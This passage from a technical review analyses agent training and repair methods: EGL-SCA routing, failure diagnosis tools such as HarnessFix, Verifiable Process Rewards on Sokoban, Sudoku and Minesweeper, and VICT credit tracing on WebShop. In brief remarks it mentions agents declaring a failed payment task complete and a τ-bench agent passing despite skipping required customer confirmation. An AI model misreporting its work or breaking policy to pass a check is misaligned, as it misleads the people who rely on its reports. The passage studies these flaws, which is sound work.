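Removing the tools lowers the score by 54 percentage points, compared with 2.5 for removing the routing. Without tools, the trained agent does little better than the same model simply instructed to reason step by step, which scores 34.6%. Most of EGL-SCA's performance therefore comes from running the computation in programs.

The 2.5 points amount to 20 problems out of 800. Yuan and colleagues also trained the full system three more times, with 150 episodes per run, and these agents averaged 92.0%, 91.9% and 93.1%. The version without routing scored below all four full runs, so routing probably helps a little. But there is only one run without it, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

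Yuan and colleagues make the stronger claim that routing prevents what they call "update thrashing", in which the system keeps rewriting instructions that were fine and unlearns behaviour that worked. The main run accepted 2 instruction changes and added 27 tools, while the run without routing accepted 22 changes and added 39 tools. The full system scored 93.6% on their measure of how reliably the agent follows the required procedure, and the version without routing scored 78.8%.

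The three extra runs undercut this explanation. They used routing but recorded 20, 22 and 17 instruction changes in half as many episodes. These counts may not be exactly comparable with the main run's, which covers accepted changes, because the table for the extra runs says only "instruction mutations". The extra runs' average success was 92.3%, and their best agents followed the procedure 98–100% of the time, so routing evidently doesn't guarantee few edits, and agents can still do well after many. The runs also recorded only 1, 2 and 0 changes to existing tools. Their toolboxes grew almost entirely through new programs, so they provide hardly any evidence on how well the rule gets faulty programs repaired.

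On G-Real, AgentSquare solved every problem and EGL-SCA about four in five. The problems are graph colouring, travelling salesman and vertex cover, all NP-hard, and the ready-made toolbox evidently worked better on them than the programs the agent had written. EGL-SCA's full-length run scored 79.5%, slightly below the 81.0% average of the shorter extra runs. This doesn't support Yuan and colleagues' explanation that the extra runs had weaker G-Real results because of their shorter training, or their claim that a fully trained agent "routinely masters these edge cases". EGL-SCA's higher overall average comes mostly from a single benchmark, where it scored 97.0% to AgentSquare's 63.5%.

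### Starting with easy problems

The training problems have four levels of difficulty, and each problem family moves up a level once the agent has solved two of its problems at the current level. With this curriculum the agent passed 79.1% of its training episodes, compared with 71.6% when every problem came from the hardest level. Forge also benefited from a curriculum, but Yuan and colleagues give a reason specific to diagnosis, which is that several things go wrong at once on a hard problem and the evidence becomes too noisy to locate the fault. Once an agent has learned to parse reliably, its remaining errors occur in fewer places.

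The overall comparison automatically favours the curriculum because some of its problems are easier. On the hardest level alone, the reported advantage is 5 points, which appears to be the difference between the curriculum run's 76.6% pass rate over 158 hardest-level episodes and the other run's 71.6%. If so, the comparison is still uneven, because the curriculum run had already built a stock of tools when it reached its first hardest-level problem in episode 116, while the other run's average includes its earliest episodes. The difference also has a sampling error of about 4 points. The explanation is plausible, but these numbers only weakly support it.

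### What would replace the reference data

Each branch of the routing rule relies on something that the problem generator supplies. Many open-ended tasks have no equivalent.

To detect a parsing error, the system compares the agent's record with the hidden true graph, which exists because the generator built it before writing the text. If a manager asks an agent to "find a convenient venue for the team", there is no true version to compare against. Experts could write down the intended requirements for a sample of tasks, the agent could ask the manager, or an LLM judge could compare the agent's interpretation with the request. The judge is the cheapest option, but it may misread the request just as the agent did. If both take "convenient" to mean "close to the office" when half the team works from home, the judge will approve the parse and the system will wrongly attribute the failure to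 a tool.

Tool choice depends on typed task descriptions, which list the required fields, possible constraints and answer format for each problem family. Each tool has a matching description of what it handles, so a program can compare the two. For open-ended work, somebody would first have to write such descriptions, and models can't yet do this reliably. *Tool-Genesis* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build tools from abstract requirements, found that even leading models struggled to define precise interfaces in one try. It is also harder to say which tool is wrong, because agents on open-ended tasks can reach the same goal through different tools, as Feng, Qi and colleagues point out in *Reward Engine* (2026). To show that a choice was bad, a developer may have to rerun the task with another tool and compare the results.

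Tool logic requires a reference answer or an exact check of the proposed one. When neither is available, the usual substitutes are partial tests and rubrics. Reward Engine has a model write both, using the task and some initial attempts, and then freezes them so that the standard can't drift while the agent improves. On two benchmarks, the resulting scores reversed the official graders' ordering of two candidate outputs in 17.7% and 19.5% of pairs, so a system that relied on these scores could accept a harmful repair.

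These errors also compound, because the rule must rule out a fault in each stage before it can attribute the failure to the next. As a rough illustration, if each of the three checks were right 85% of the time and their errors were independent, all three would be right in 0.85³, or about 61%, of cases.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that the method helps most directly where tasks allow structured checks or executable validation, and that open-ended settings "may require weaker or learned verifiers". They also note that they tested only graph tasks with one base model.

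### Diagnosis on less structured tasks

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how well diagnosis works with less reference data. It covers 220 failed runs of three agent systems on web research, general assistance and software tasks. An LLM-based investigator given the correct answer identified the responsible component in 65.9% of cases and the decisive step in 30.3%. Without the answer, accuracy was 59.1% for components and 26.1% for steps. Hiding each component's inputs and the description of the system lowered accuracy more, to 54% for components and 17% for steps, even with the correct answer. A detailed log therefore helps the investigator more than the correct answer does, and developers can usually record one even when they have no answer key.

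Routing depends more on finding the faulty component than the exact step, and the component is easier to find. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long transcripts, more than twice as often as it named the right step. But a repair also depends on the kind of fault. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports that a plain LLM judge, using GPT-4o or GPT-5.1, classified the type of failure correctly in 18–21% of cases. Converting the log into a structured graph of steps beforehand raised accuracy to 42–46%.

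HarnessFix, which Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) present in *From Failed Trajectories to Reliable LLM Agents*, is the closest counterpart to EGL-SCA for broader tasks. It repairs an agent's harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model. It first links each step in the log to the information the step used and to the file or prompt that governs it. A model then attributes the failure to a step and to one or more of seven harness layers. In one case from AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps, an attempt to create a payment request failed, yet the harness let the agent declare the task complete. HarnessFix attributed the failure partly to the completion check, and its repair required evidence of an actual payment request before the agent could finish.

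On 80 failed runs that human annotators had labelled, the links raised accuracy in finding the responsible step from 55.0% to 85.0%, and the score for naming the layer (an F1 score, which balances missed and false identifications) from 58.4 to 86.2. Diagnosis also made a large difference to the repaired agents:

| Task completion | Original harness | Repaired without diagnosis | Repaired with diagnosis |
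|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (research questions) | 43.3% | 51.1% | 61.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | 45.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% |
| AppWorld | 36.7% | 38.1% | 43.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 Verified (command line) | 17.6% | 21.6% | 26.5% |

More than half of the improvement disappears in every row when the system works from summaries of the raw logs instead. Diagnosis matters much more here than in EGL-SCA, possibly because a general-purpose harness has many more parts that an undirected edit could wrongly change. The test sets are small, from 34 to 100 tasks, although each score averages three runs. HarnessFix also still accepts a repair only if the agent does better on separate validation tasks without too many new failures, so it can discard many repairs based on a wrong diagnosis. Without this check, the GAIA score was 55.6%.

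If the final answer is known, a system can use it to construct some of the missing intermediate evidence. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) gives the agent the correct answer and has it produce a run that leads there. A second agent rejects runs that merely repeat the answer. The system compares a failed run with the successful one and treats the first point where they differ as the likely cause of the failure. On an in-house set of telecoms questions, this raised accuracy from 43.4% to 86.9%, but only to 57.8% without the reference runs. However, the first difference isn't always a mistake, since the failed run may have begun a different valid approach.

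A failed run may not have a single cause. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 cases from a standard failure-attribution benchmark and considered the human labels uncertain in 14. Some runs contained several tries at the task, each with its own mistake. In others, one agent gave a bad instruction and a second agent carried it out badly. EGL-SCA settles such cases by convention, blaming the earliest stage. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* instead blames a later component if it was supposed to catch the error and missed it. For the same run, one convention might lead a developer to fix the parser and the other to fix the checker, and either repair could work.

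Ma and colleagues' system therefore tests a diagnosis by editing the suspected instruction or plan, rerunning the task from that point and checking whether the result improves. On two sets of research tasks, this turned 18% and 28% of failed runs into successes and confirmed or refuted between 30% and 60% of the proposed diagnoses. The rest stayed unresolved, so a developer could not rely on the method alone.

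A single failure may also be bad luck. *Harnesses That Improve Themselves* (2026) warns that one failed run can mix random slips, such as a mistyped search pattern, with lasting faults in the harness. Its framework groups similar failures across tasks before proposing an edit. If the tools worked and every attempt failed for lack of subject knowledge, it makes no edit. HarnessEvolve also groups failures by cause, and its accuracy on the telecoms questions dropped from 86.9% to 68.6% without this step. EGL-SCA can respond to one episode at a time with less risk because its evidence about that episode is exact.

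Agents can still improve without reference answers. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) describes a method that revises an agent's context, the accumulated guidance it reads before and during a task. On AppWorld, the method improved on the unmodified agent by an average of 14.8% without using correct answers during adaptation. It edits only the context, so it doesn't involve choosing whether to change the instructions or a tool.

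## Solvers that judge every move: Verifiable Process Rewards

EGL-SCA uses exact evidence to choose which part of an agent to edit. On some puzzles, exact evidence can also provide numerical credit, because a solver can judge each move as soon as the model proposes it. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained language models this way on Sokoban, Sudoku and Minesweeper. They then corrupted some of the solver's labels on purpose, and on customer-service tasks they replaced the solver with a language model. (This is a different team from the one that built EGL-SCA.)

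An earlier version of the paper used tic-tac-toe instead of Sokoban and compared moves differently. The October 2026 version includes the corrupted labels and the customer-service tasks.

### Turning a solver into a step reward

Verifiable Process Rewards (VPR) gives a move +1 if the solver prefers it, 0 if it is any other legal move, and −1 if it is illegal. What counts as preferred depends on the puzzle.

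In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto target squares but cannot pull them. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, so one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable long before the game ends. The solver searches ahead through sequences of moves to find which next moves lead towards a solution.

If a Sudoku puzzle has only one solution, a program can compute it in advance and compare every digit the agent writes with it. Suppose the row, column and box of an empty cell still allow a 3 or a 7, and the solution has a 7. Writing 7 earns +1, while writing 3 earns 0 immediately, even though it breaks no rule yet and the conflict may not show for another twenty turns. Trying to overwrite a printed digit earns −1.

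Minesweeper is harder to judge because the visible board doesn't determine where all the mines are. The solver considers every arrangement of mines that fits the revealed numbers, and computes for each hidden cell

P(mine in the cell) = (fitting arrangements with a mine there) / (all fitting arrangements).

In the earlier version, the verifier accepts a move that reveals a cell with the lowest mine probability or flags a cell whose mine probability is 1. Suppose cells A, B and C are still hidden, and the revealed numbers imply that there is exactly one mine among A and B and exactly one among A, B and C. The mine must be in A or B, so the probabilities for A, B and C are 1/2, 1/2 and 0. Revealing C earns credit, but revealing A does not, even if A turns out to be safe.

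Unlike an outcome reward, the solver's reward separates good decisions from good luck. If the safest cell has a 20% chance of hiding a mine, the model earns credit for choosing it, even in the one game in five where it hits the mine and loses. But the safest cell is not always the best choice for winning, since a slightly riskier one may reveal more about the rest of the board. Choosing the safest cell therefore only approximates good play, even though the solver's probabilities are exact.

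### Four candidates from one position

VPR samples four candidate moves from the same position and compares their scores. It then plays a move with the highest score and samples four more from the new position.

Suppose the four candidates in a game of Sokoban earn +1, 0, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0, so subtracting it leaves advantages of +1, 0, 0 and −1. (Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, would stretch them to +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41 and keep the order.) Now suppose a fault swaps the labels of the best move and one of the other legal moves:

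| Candidate | Advantage with correct labels | Advantage after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Push the box towards its target | +1 | 0 |
| Step left | 0 | +1 |
| Step right | 0 | 0 |
| Walk into a wall | −1 | −1 |

With correct labels, the update makes the push more likely. After the swap it makes the step to the left more likely, and the push tends to lose probability because the probabilities have to add up to 1. The model still learns not to walk into walls.

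Comparing four candidate moves from the same board removes noise caused by differences in difficulty between boards. The earlier version of VPR gave each move its own reward but compared it with moves at the same turn in up to 127 other games, which had started from different boards. Moves on easy boards therefore tended to look good and moves on hard boards tended to look bad, regardless of the model's skill.

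A group of single moves is also less likely than a group of whole games to receive identical rewards. If the model finds the solver's move 30% of the time and otherwise makes some other legal move, all four candidates earn the same reward in 0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴, or about 25%, of cases. Winning a game that needs eight such moves in a row would take about 15,000 attempts on average, so nearly every GRPO group would contain only failures and produce no update.

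The scheme has two drawbacks. First, the verifier must be able to score a move before it is played. A puzzle solver can do this, but a software test suite usually has nothing to test until the agent has changed the code. Second, playing the best candidate changes which positions the model trains on. If the model finds the right move half the time, at least one of four candidates is right in 94% of cases, so training games go much better than they would with one try per move. When the model later gets only one try, it will reach bad positions that it seldom saw in training.

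### Results on the puzzles

Yuan and colleagues compared VPR with GRPO, which received only an outcome reward.

| Success rate | VPR | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 28.4% | 12.2% |
| Sudoku | 80.6% | 29.0% |
| Minesweeper | 32.6% | 4.2% |

These differences are large, but the experiment doesn't isolate their cause. The two methods weren't matched for compute, so the table mixes the effect of better credit with the effect of unequal training. The error bars cover only repeated evaluations of the same trained models, so they reflect how precisely each model was measured but not how much its score would change if it were retrained with a different random seed.

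The earlier version reported much smaller gaps between VPR and an outcome reward, with 56.3% against 48.4% on Sudoku and 10.4% against 3.9% on Minesweeper. Comparing candidates from one position probably accounts for some of the increase. But the outcome-reward baseline on Sudoku dropped from 48.4% to 29.0%, so other conditions evidently changed too.

*CAST* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests the same idea more cleanly. Its solver computes N, the number of moves still needed to win from a given position, and the credit for a move is N before the move minus N after it. An optimal move gets +1, a wasted move 0, and a harmful move a negative number. A push that makes a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable when eight moves remained gets −8. To stop such moves from dominating the update, CAST applies asinh, which shrinks −8 to −2.78 and 1 to 0.88, so that push counts about three times as much as an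 optimal move instead of eight times. After rescaling, CAST multiplies this signal by 0.1 and adds it to the usual outcome advantage.

CAST is DAPO, a variant of GRPO, with a solver signal added. Wang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model three times with each method and averaged the results. In the third game, the puzzle Rush Hour, the player slides vehicles out of the way of a red car.

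| Success rate in % | Sokoban | Minesweeper | Rush Hour | Average | Average on harder boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.3 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 16.6 | 5.9 |
| GRPO | 71.3 | 9.7 | 53.8 | 44.9 | 19.2 |
| DAPO | 71.9 | 29.8 | 32.5 | 44.7 | 18.7 |
| CAST | 77.0 | 44.7 | 64.7 | 62.1 | 28.4 |

Adding the solver signal to DAPO raised the average by 17 points, and the gain held up on boards harder than any in training. This is better evidence than the VPR comparison that judging each move helps. The size of VPR's advantage is less certain. GRPO and DAPO both use only the outcome reward, yet DAPO scored three times as high as GRPO on Minesweeper and much lower on Rush Hour, so a different outcome-reward algorithm might have narrowed the gap between 32.6% and 4.2%.

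CAST's 77% on Sokoban isn't evidence that it is a better method than VPR, because the two projects used different boards. These scores also leave a lot of room for improvement. Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, averaged 79.9% on the same three games and 64.0% on the harder boards, without any training by Wang and colleagues.

CAST and VPR treat luck differently. CAST judges a Minesweeper position by having a solver play on from it. The solver can't see the hidden mines, but when it has to guess, their actual locations determine whether it survives. The credit for a move therefore depends partly on information the model couldn't have had. A reckless reveal that happens to be safe can earn a positive score under CAST, but VPR's probability rule would not reward it.

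The exact solver takes almost no time to run. In CAST's Sokoban runs, the language model's text generation took 99.9% of the time spent playing a game, and solver queries took about 0.01%. A fair comparison between VPR and GRPO therefore mostly needs to match how much text each method generates and learns from.

### When the solver's labels are wrong

Yuan and colleagues repeated the Sokoban training after flipping a share of the labels.

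| Labels flipped | Sokoban success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 28.4% |
| 20% | 14.6% |
| 40% | 16.8% |
| GRPO, for comparison | 12.2% |

With one label in five wrong, VPR lost most of its lead over GRPO, a bigger loss than average rewards would suggest. Suppose that with probability q the best move swaps labels with one of two other legal moves, chosen at random. The best move then gets an average reward of 1 − q, and each of the other two gets q/2. These averages are 0.8 and 0.1 when q is 20%, and 0.6 and 0.2 when q is 40%. The best move stays ahead in both cases, so enough training should still lead towards it, though more slowly.

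The commit step could explain why the actual damage was greater. If the corrupted labels also decide which candidate VPR plays, each error sends the game into a worse position. With a 20% chance of error per turn, only 11% of ten-move games avoid every error. A bad push may make the puzzle unsolvable, and the solver then has no good move to recommend for the rest of the game.

By this account, flipping 40% of the labels should do more harm than flipping 20%, but the score was 2.2 points higher at 40%. Variation between training runs is the simpler explanation, though heavy corruption may be no worse than moderate corruption once the clean signal is gone. The error bars don't include variation between runs, so we can't infer the shape of the curve from this result. The drop from 28.4% is much larger and probably real.

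Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In the mathematics experiments of *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong reference answers rose. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that Qwen models still improved on new problems after training on almost completely corrupted answers, while Llama models mostly overfitted to the wrong ones. A score that does not drop when answers are corrupted may therefore reflect the base model's existing abilities more than what the model learned from the verifier.

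Errors from a weak solver can do more harm than these random flips did. The earlier version of VPR judged tic-tac-toe moves with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of each move by simulating many continuations. Yuan and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move and tested the trained models against a strong opponent. The score is the average result, where 0 is the best that anyone can achieve against perfect play:

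| Judge | Playing first | Playing second |
|---|---|---|
| No training | −0.31 | −0.35 |
| 100 simulations | −0.48 | −0.52 |
| 1,000 simulations | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| 10,000 simulations | −0.09 | −0.11 |

Training with the weakest judge left the model worse than no training. An opening position has nine possible moves, so 100 simulations come to about 11 per move, and such a shallow search can easily miss a forced reply. It may well keep overrating the same moves that look strong. Repeated errors like these consistently train the model toward bad moves, while random flips partly cancel over thousands of positions.

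Even the strongest judge here is not fully exact. With perfect play, all nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw, but a rule that accepts only the highest estimated value will usually accept one and reject the other eight. The earlier version describes its rewards as noise-free, which is fair for Sudoku but too strong for a search that relies on estimated values.

The same version also tested a baseline that assigned step credit without a solver. The policy played out each position 100 times, and the reward for a move was the change in the estimated chance of success. On Sudoku this scored 34.7%, well below the 48.4% of the plain outcome reward, which suggests that step scores do not help if they are noisy enough.

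Some approximations do little harm, though. For Rush Hour, Wang and colleagues replaced CAST's exact solver with a small neural network that had learned to value positions by playing 8,000 training puzzles. They did not train it on the solver's distances, but they added a hint that counted the occupied squares between the red car and the exit. The model trained with this network finished slightly below the one trained with the exact solver and above all the other trained baselines. CAST also keeps the outcome reward in its update, which partly protects training when the move-level signal is wrong. The balance between the outcome reward and the move-level signal matters even with an exact solver. On Sokoban, putting much more weight on the solver signal made the validation score rise quickly, peak early and then decline.

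### What theory says about judging each move

The earlier version of VPR includes a mathematical argument in its main text, which starts by showing that, for a fixed set of positions, rewarding accepted moves is at first equivalent to training the model to imitate its own moves that the verifier accepted. The path-planning result was similar but applied to whole paths, with outcome rewards amounting to supervised training on the correct paths the model had just sampled.

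The next step compares the strength of the two signals in a deliberately simple game. The model makes T independent choices, gets each one right with probability p, and wins only if all are right. One parameter controls p. The average size of the update is then

- T × p × (1 − p) with a reward for each correct move
- T × pᵀ × (1 − p) with a reward for winning.

The ratio between them is 1/pᵀ⁻¹. For 40 moves at 90% accuracy, the step reward gives a signal about 61 times as strong. At 99% accuracy the ratio is only about 1.5, so step rewards matter most while the model is weak. GRPO strengthens the signal from rare wins by dividing by the standard deviation, but the size of this boost depends on the group size and doesn't grow with T, so it can't offset an exponential decline.

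This doesn't contradict the proof in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that outcome rewards are not much harder to learn from, because that proof doesn't apply to a model that almost never wins. The simple game also exaggerates the problem for tasks where an agent can recover from mistakes. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that without this all-or-nothing structure, the advantage of judging every move may be only a constant factor.

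The part on reliability says how far a faulty verifier can bend the update. Let ε be the share of the model's moves on which the faulty verifier disagrees with a correct one, and C the largest push that a single move can give to the model's parameters. Then

size of the error in the average update ≤ C × ε.

The earlier version concludes that the damage grows in proportion to the error rate, "with no horizon-dependent amplification". The formula supports only a weaker conclusion, for three reasons.

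It gives a maximum for the error in one average update but does not predict the success rate after training. The Sokoban results neither confirm nor refute it.

The bound also applies to an average over turns from a fixed set of positions. According to the paper's appendix, adding up the turns of a game, as the training objective does, may make the bound depend on the game's length again. And when a wrong label changes the move VPR commits, the later positions change too, which violates the assumption that positions are fixed.

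Finally, a small error can matter a great deal when the correct signal is also small. In the same simple game, if the model is right 99% of the time and the verifier accepts everything, the verifier is wrong about only 1% of moves. But the model's wrong moves earn the same reward as its right ones, so no learning signal remains. A verifier can therefore have a low error rate over all moves and still fail on exactly the moves that training needs to correct.

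The October 2026 version puts the theory in an appendix and states it more cautiously, which seems right. The argument gives good reasons to expect step rewards to help in long games with a reliable judge, but it doesn't establish how reliable the judge has to be.

### A language model in place of the solver

No solver exists for a conversation with a customer. To test whether VPR can work there, Yuan and colleagues had an expert LLM judge the agent's actions on τ²-bench (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated customer-service tasks in three domains. In airline and retail, the agent talks to a simulated customer, follows a written company policy and uses tools to read or change a database, for example to alter a reservation. In telecom, the customer also has 30 tools, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off on a simulated phone. The agent can't use these itself,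 so it has to talk the customer through the repair.

The expert is a learned verifier that can see the reference actions, which the benchmark hides from the agent. Its job is closer to grading with an answer key than to judging an action from scratch, so its verdicts are more reliable than an ordinary judge's, at least when the agent stays close to the reference. If the agent finds another valid way to help the customer, the reference actions could mislead the expert.

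Yuan and colleagues trained on airline and retail tasks, held back some of each for testing, and kept all telecom tasks out of training.

| Success rate | VPR with expert | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Airline, held-out tasks | 46.4% | 34.8% |
| Retail, held-out tasks | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Telecom, unseen domain | 22.5% | 13.5% |

VPR leads by 9 to 12 points in every domain, but the test sets are small. The whole airline domain has 50 tasks, and the airline percentages are consistent with 32 and 24 successes in 69 attempts, which would be three attempts at each of 23 tasks. Even if all these attempts were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 8 points. VPR also leads in retail, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

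The outcome reward may also be noisier here than in a puzzle. Barres and colleagues found that the simulated customer made errors in 40% of retail conversations and critical errors in 12%. An agent can therefore do everything properly and still fail, receiving no outcome reward. A judge that scores each action can still give credit for the good ones.

The untrained model scored 20.2% on telecom, so GRPO training on the other two domains made it clearly worse there, while VPR training left it about the same. The three percentages fit 77 successes for VPR, 69 for the untrained model and 46 for GRPO, out of 342 attempts at the 114 standard telecom tasks. VPR's eight extra successes over the untrained model amount to 2.3 points, with a standard error of at least 3, so they are no real evidence of improvement. One possible reason for GRPO's decline is that airline and retail tasks reward an agent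 for making changes itself, which is of little use in telecom tasks where the customer has to operate the phone.

VPR also lowered the number of telecom tasks solved in all three trials, compared with the untrained model. An agent can have a higher average success rate and still be less reliable. For example, if there are ten tasks with three trials each, an agent that solves two tasks every time and fails the rest succeeds in 6 of 30 trials, or 20%. An agent that solves one task every time and four others once each succeeds in 7 of 30, or 23%, but solves only one task reliably. The first agent is better for a company that wants the same request handled properly every time.

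## Tracing credit through final-state checks in shopping and service tasks

In the customer-service tasks from the last section, an exact program can still judge the result. When the conversation ends, the program compares the database with the one the correct actions would have produced. A program that checks only the final state is a final-state verifier. Other final-state verifiers check whether a shopping agent bought the right item, or whether an agent in a simulated house put the right object in the right place.

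The agent may reach the right final state by any route, which suits conversations that unfold differently each time. But a single check at the end doesn't measure efficiency or the quality of the interaction, as *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) notes. It can also miss a broken rule. In τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, an agent can process a return without the customer's confirmation, which violates the company's policy, and still pass (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024).

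### A purchase that fails on one attribute

Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a simulated online shop with 1.18 million products. The agent searches, opens product pages, selects options and buys. The reward for the purchase is

type match × (attributes matched + options matched + 1 if the price is within budget) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1).

One WebShop instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers for rainy weather, with puffy soles, for less than 90 dollars. The purchase is scored on two attributes (waterproof and soft sole), one option (the colour) and a price limit. Suppose the agent buys a pair for 70 dollars with soft soles and the right colour, but they aren't waterproof. The product type matches, so the reward is (1 + 1 + 1)/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.75. WebShop also reports strict success, which requires a reward of exactly 1, so this purchase doesn't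 count as a success. One version of the reward in *ShopSimulator* (2026) multiplies the parts instead of averaging them, so one missed constraint sharply lowers the whole score.

When the reward is strict success and two of eight attempts succeed, every action in a failed attempt gets the same GRPO advantage of −0.58, including the search, the click on the product page, the choice of colour and the purchase. Yet the verifier checked each requirement separately to compute the score, so it had already found that only one requirement failed.

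### Opening up the verifier

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VICT*, use this discarded information. Their method, published in August 2026, has four steps:

1. A programmer writes an adapter, a small program that exposes the verifier's checks one by one. Together the checks must reproduce the original score, both on ordinary attempts and on attempts altered to make particular checks fail. VICT ignores any group of checks that doesn't pass this test.
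2. The adapter links checks to actions. An action gets a link if it changed a fact that the check reads, revealed that fact, made a final commitment such as a purchase, or did something forbidden. These links come from logs and fixed rules, without a model's opinion about which actions seem relevant.
3. VICT looks for a small set of checks that decided the outcome. If the attempt did better than its group, these are passed checks whose removal would lower the score. If it did worse, they are failed checks whose repair would raise it. VICT recalculates the score with edited check results, so it doesn't need to rerun the agent.
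4. Each action linked to a decisive check gets a correction on top of its usual advantage:

final advantage = GRPO advantage + λ × (correction, limited to between −c and c).

If any part of this chain is missing or ambiguous, VICT abstains, and the action keeps its ordinary GRPO advantage.

For the sneakers, repairing the waterproof check would raise the strict score from 0 to 1, so that check alone explains the failure. Nothing the agent did could make the shoes waterproof, but clicking Buy committed it to them, and the link therefore leads to that click. The default λ makes a typical correction about half as large as a typical GRPO advantage, which gives roughly these values:

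| Action | GRPO | VICT |
|---|---|---|
| Search for waterproof sneakers | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Open the product page | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Select black and blue | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Buy | −0.58 | −0.87 |

The paper is inconsistent about the third row. In its example, the agent should buy a tuxedo shirt but buys a T-shirt in the right colour and size, and Li and colleagues mark the colour and size selections as deserving positive corrections. But their formula includes only decisive checks, and a check that passed is not normally decisive in a failed attempt. With an equally large positive correction, selecting the colour would get −0.29, a third of the penalty for buying.

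A link also doesn't prove that an action caused the failure. If a badly worded search had returned no waterproof sneakers, the search would be the mistake, but the purchase would still be blamed. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that every correction rests on a recorded link to a check that mattered. Other kinds of step-level credit need similar caution. In *Credit Without Ground Truth*, Zhang (2026) restarted 30 failed household attempts from steps picked by credit scores. The attempts did not recover clearly more often than when restarted from randomly chosen steps.

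### Comparing attempts that pass through the same state

Some methods get step-level credit from the final reward without splitting the verifier's check into parts. GiGPO, which Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, looks for identical states across attempts at the same task, such as the same page of search results, and compares what the agent did next in each.

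Suppose one attempt opens the second product on the page, which is wrong, then goes back, opens the first product, which is correct, and buys it. Another attempt clicks through to the next page of results and never finds the item. GiGPO multiplies the value of a success by a constant factor for each remaining step. With a factor of 0.9, opening the first product is worth 0.9, opening the second is worth 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, and going to the next page is worth 0. GiGPO subtracts their average, 0.54, from each value and adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. Opening the correct product gets the most credit, but opening the wrong one still gets above-average credit because that attempt eventually succeeded.

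*Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with GraphGPO, which merges all the attempts in a group into one map of states and measures how many steps each state is from success. From the results page, the route through the first product takes two steps and the route through the second takes four. The next page has no route to success in the recorded attempts, so GraphGPO treats it as slightly farther away than the most distant state with a known route, which makes five steps. With the same factor of 0.9, the values are 0.81, 0.66 and 0.59, so the second product, which is the wrong one, falls just below the average of 0.69.

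GraphGPO can also credit a good step in a failed attempt if another attempt shows how to get from there to the goal. Cheng and colleagues estimate that early in training on ALFWorld, the household simulation, 22% of the steps in failed attempts made progress, while 65% of the steps in successful attempts did not.

GiGPO and GraphGPO take almost no extra computing time, but they depend on states recurring. In GiGPO's ALFWorld training, more than 65% of states recurred. Customer conversations seldom match word for word, and without repeated states GiGPO becomes ordinary GRPO. GraphGPO also needs at least one success in the group, because without one it has no goal from which to measure distance. Two attempts can also show the same screen but differ in something the verifier will check later, such as what the agent has already changed elsewhere.

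### How much the tracing adds

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models for 300 updates on ALFWorld and WebShop. The table shows success rates for the 7-billion-parameter model from their experiments and from those of Cheng and colleagues.

| Success rate in % | ALFWorld (VICT paper) | WebShop (VICT paper) | ALFWorld (GraphGPO paper) | WebShop (GraphGPO paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6 | 66.1 | 83.3 | 75.0 |
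| GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 94.3 | 78.4 |
| GraphGPO | – | – | 95.3 | 80.3 |
| VICT | 93.7 | 83.6 | – | – |
| VICT with GiGPO | 94.6 | 84.7 | – | – |

VICT leads GRPO by 16.1 points on ALFWorld and 17.5 on WebShop. However, the GRPO results match those in the 2025 GiGPO paper to the decimal, including the scores for each type of household task, so Li and colleagues probably copied them instead of training a new baseline. Cheng and colleagues report much higher GRPO scores, which would reduce VICT's lead to about 10 points on ALFWorld and 9 on WebShop. Their ALFWorld scores for GiGPO and GraphGPO are also slightly above VICT's. Comparisons between different teams' runs are rough, but these suggest that VICT's advantage over other step-level methods is clearer on WebShop.

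The controls are more informative because Li and colleagues kept the same adapters and checks and varied only how credit reached the actions.

| Credit rule | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| VICT with randomized links | 79.4% | 67.3% |
| Credit only for final commitments | 86.1% | 75.4% |
| Credit for the nearest related earlier action | 88.0% | 77.1% |
| Dense rewards, one for each check | 88.6% | 78.2% |
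| VICT without links | 89.2% | 78.7% |
| VICT without the search for decisive checks | 90.4% | 80.1% |
| Full VICT | 93.7% | 83.6% |

Randomizing the links keeps the number of actions that receive corrections the same but attaches the corrections to the wrong actions. This removes nearly all of the gain over the GRPO baseline, so the benefit doesn't come simply from giving a few actions extra credit. Better training code is also unlikely to explain VICT's results, because this control should have benefited from that too.

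Dense rewards are a simpler method that rewards the agent for every check it passes. They achieve about two-thirds of full VICT's improvement over randomized links. Most of the gain comes from using the separate checks, and VICT's tracing adds about 5 points on each benchmark. Dense rewards might be good enough for a developer with little time, though they also reward an agent for getting the colour and price right on the wrong product.

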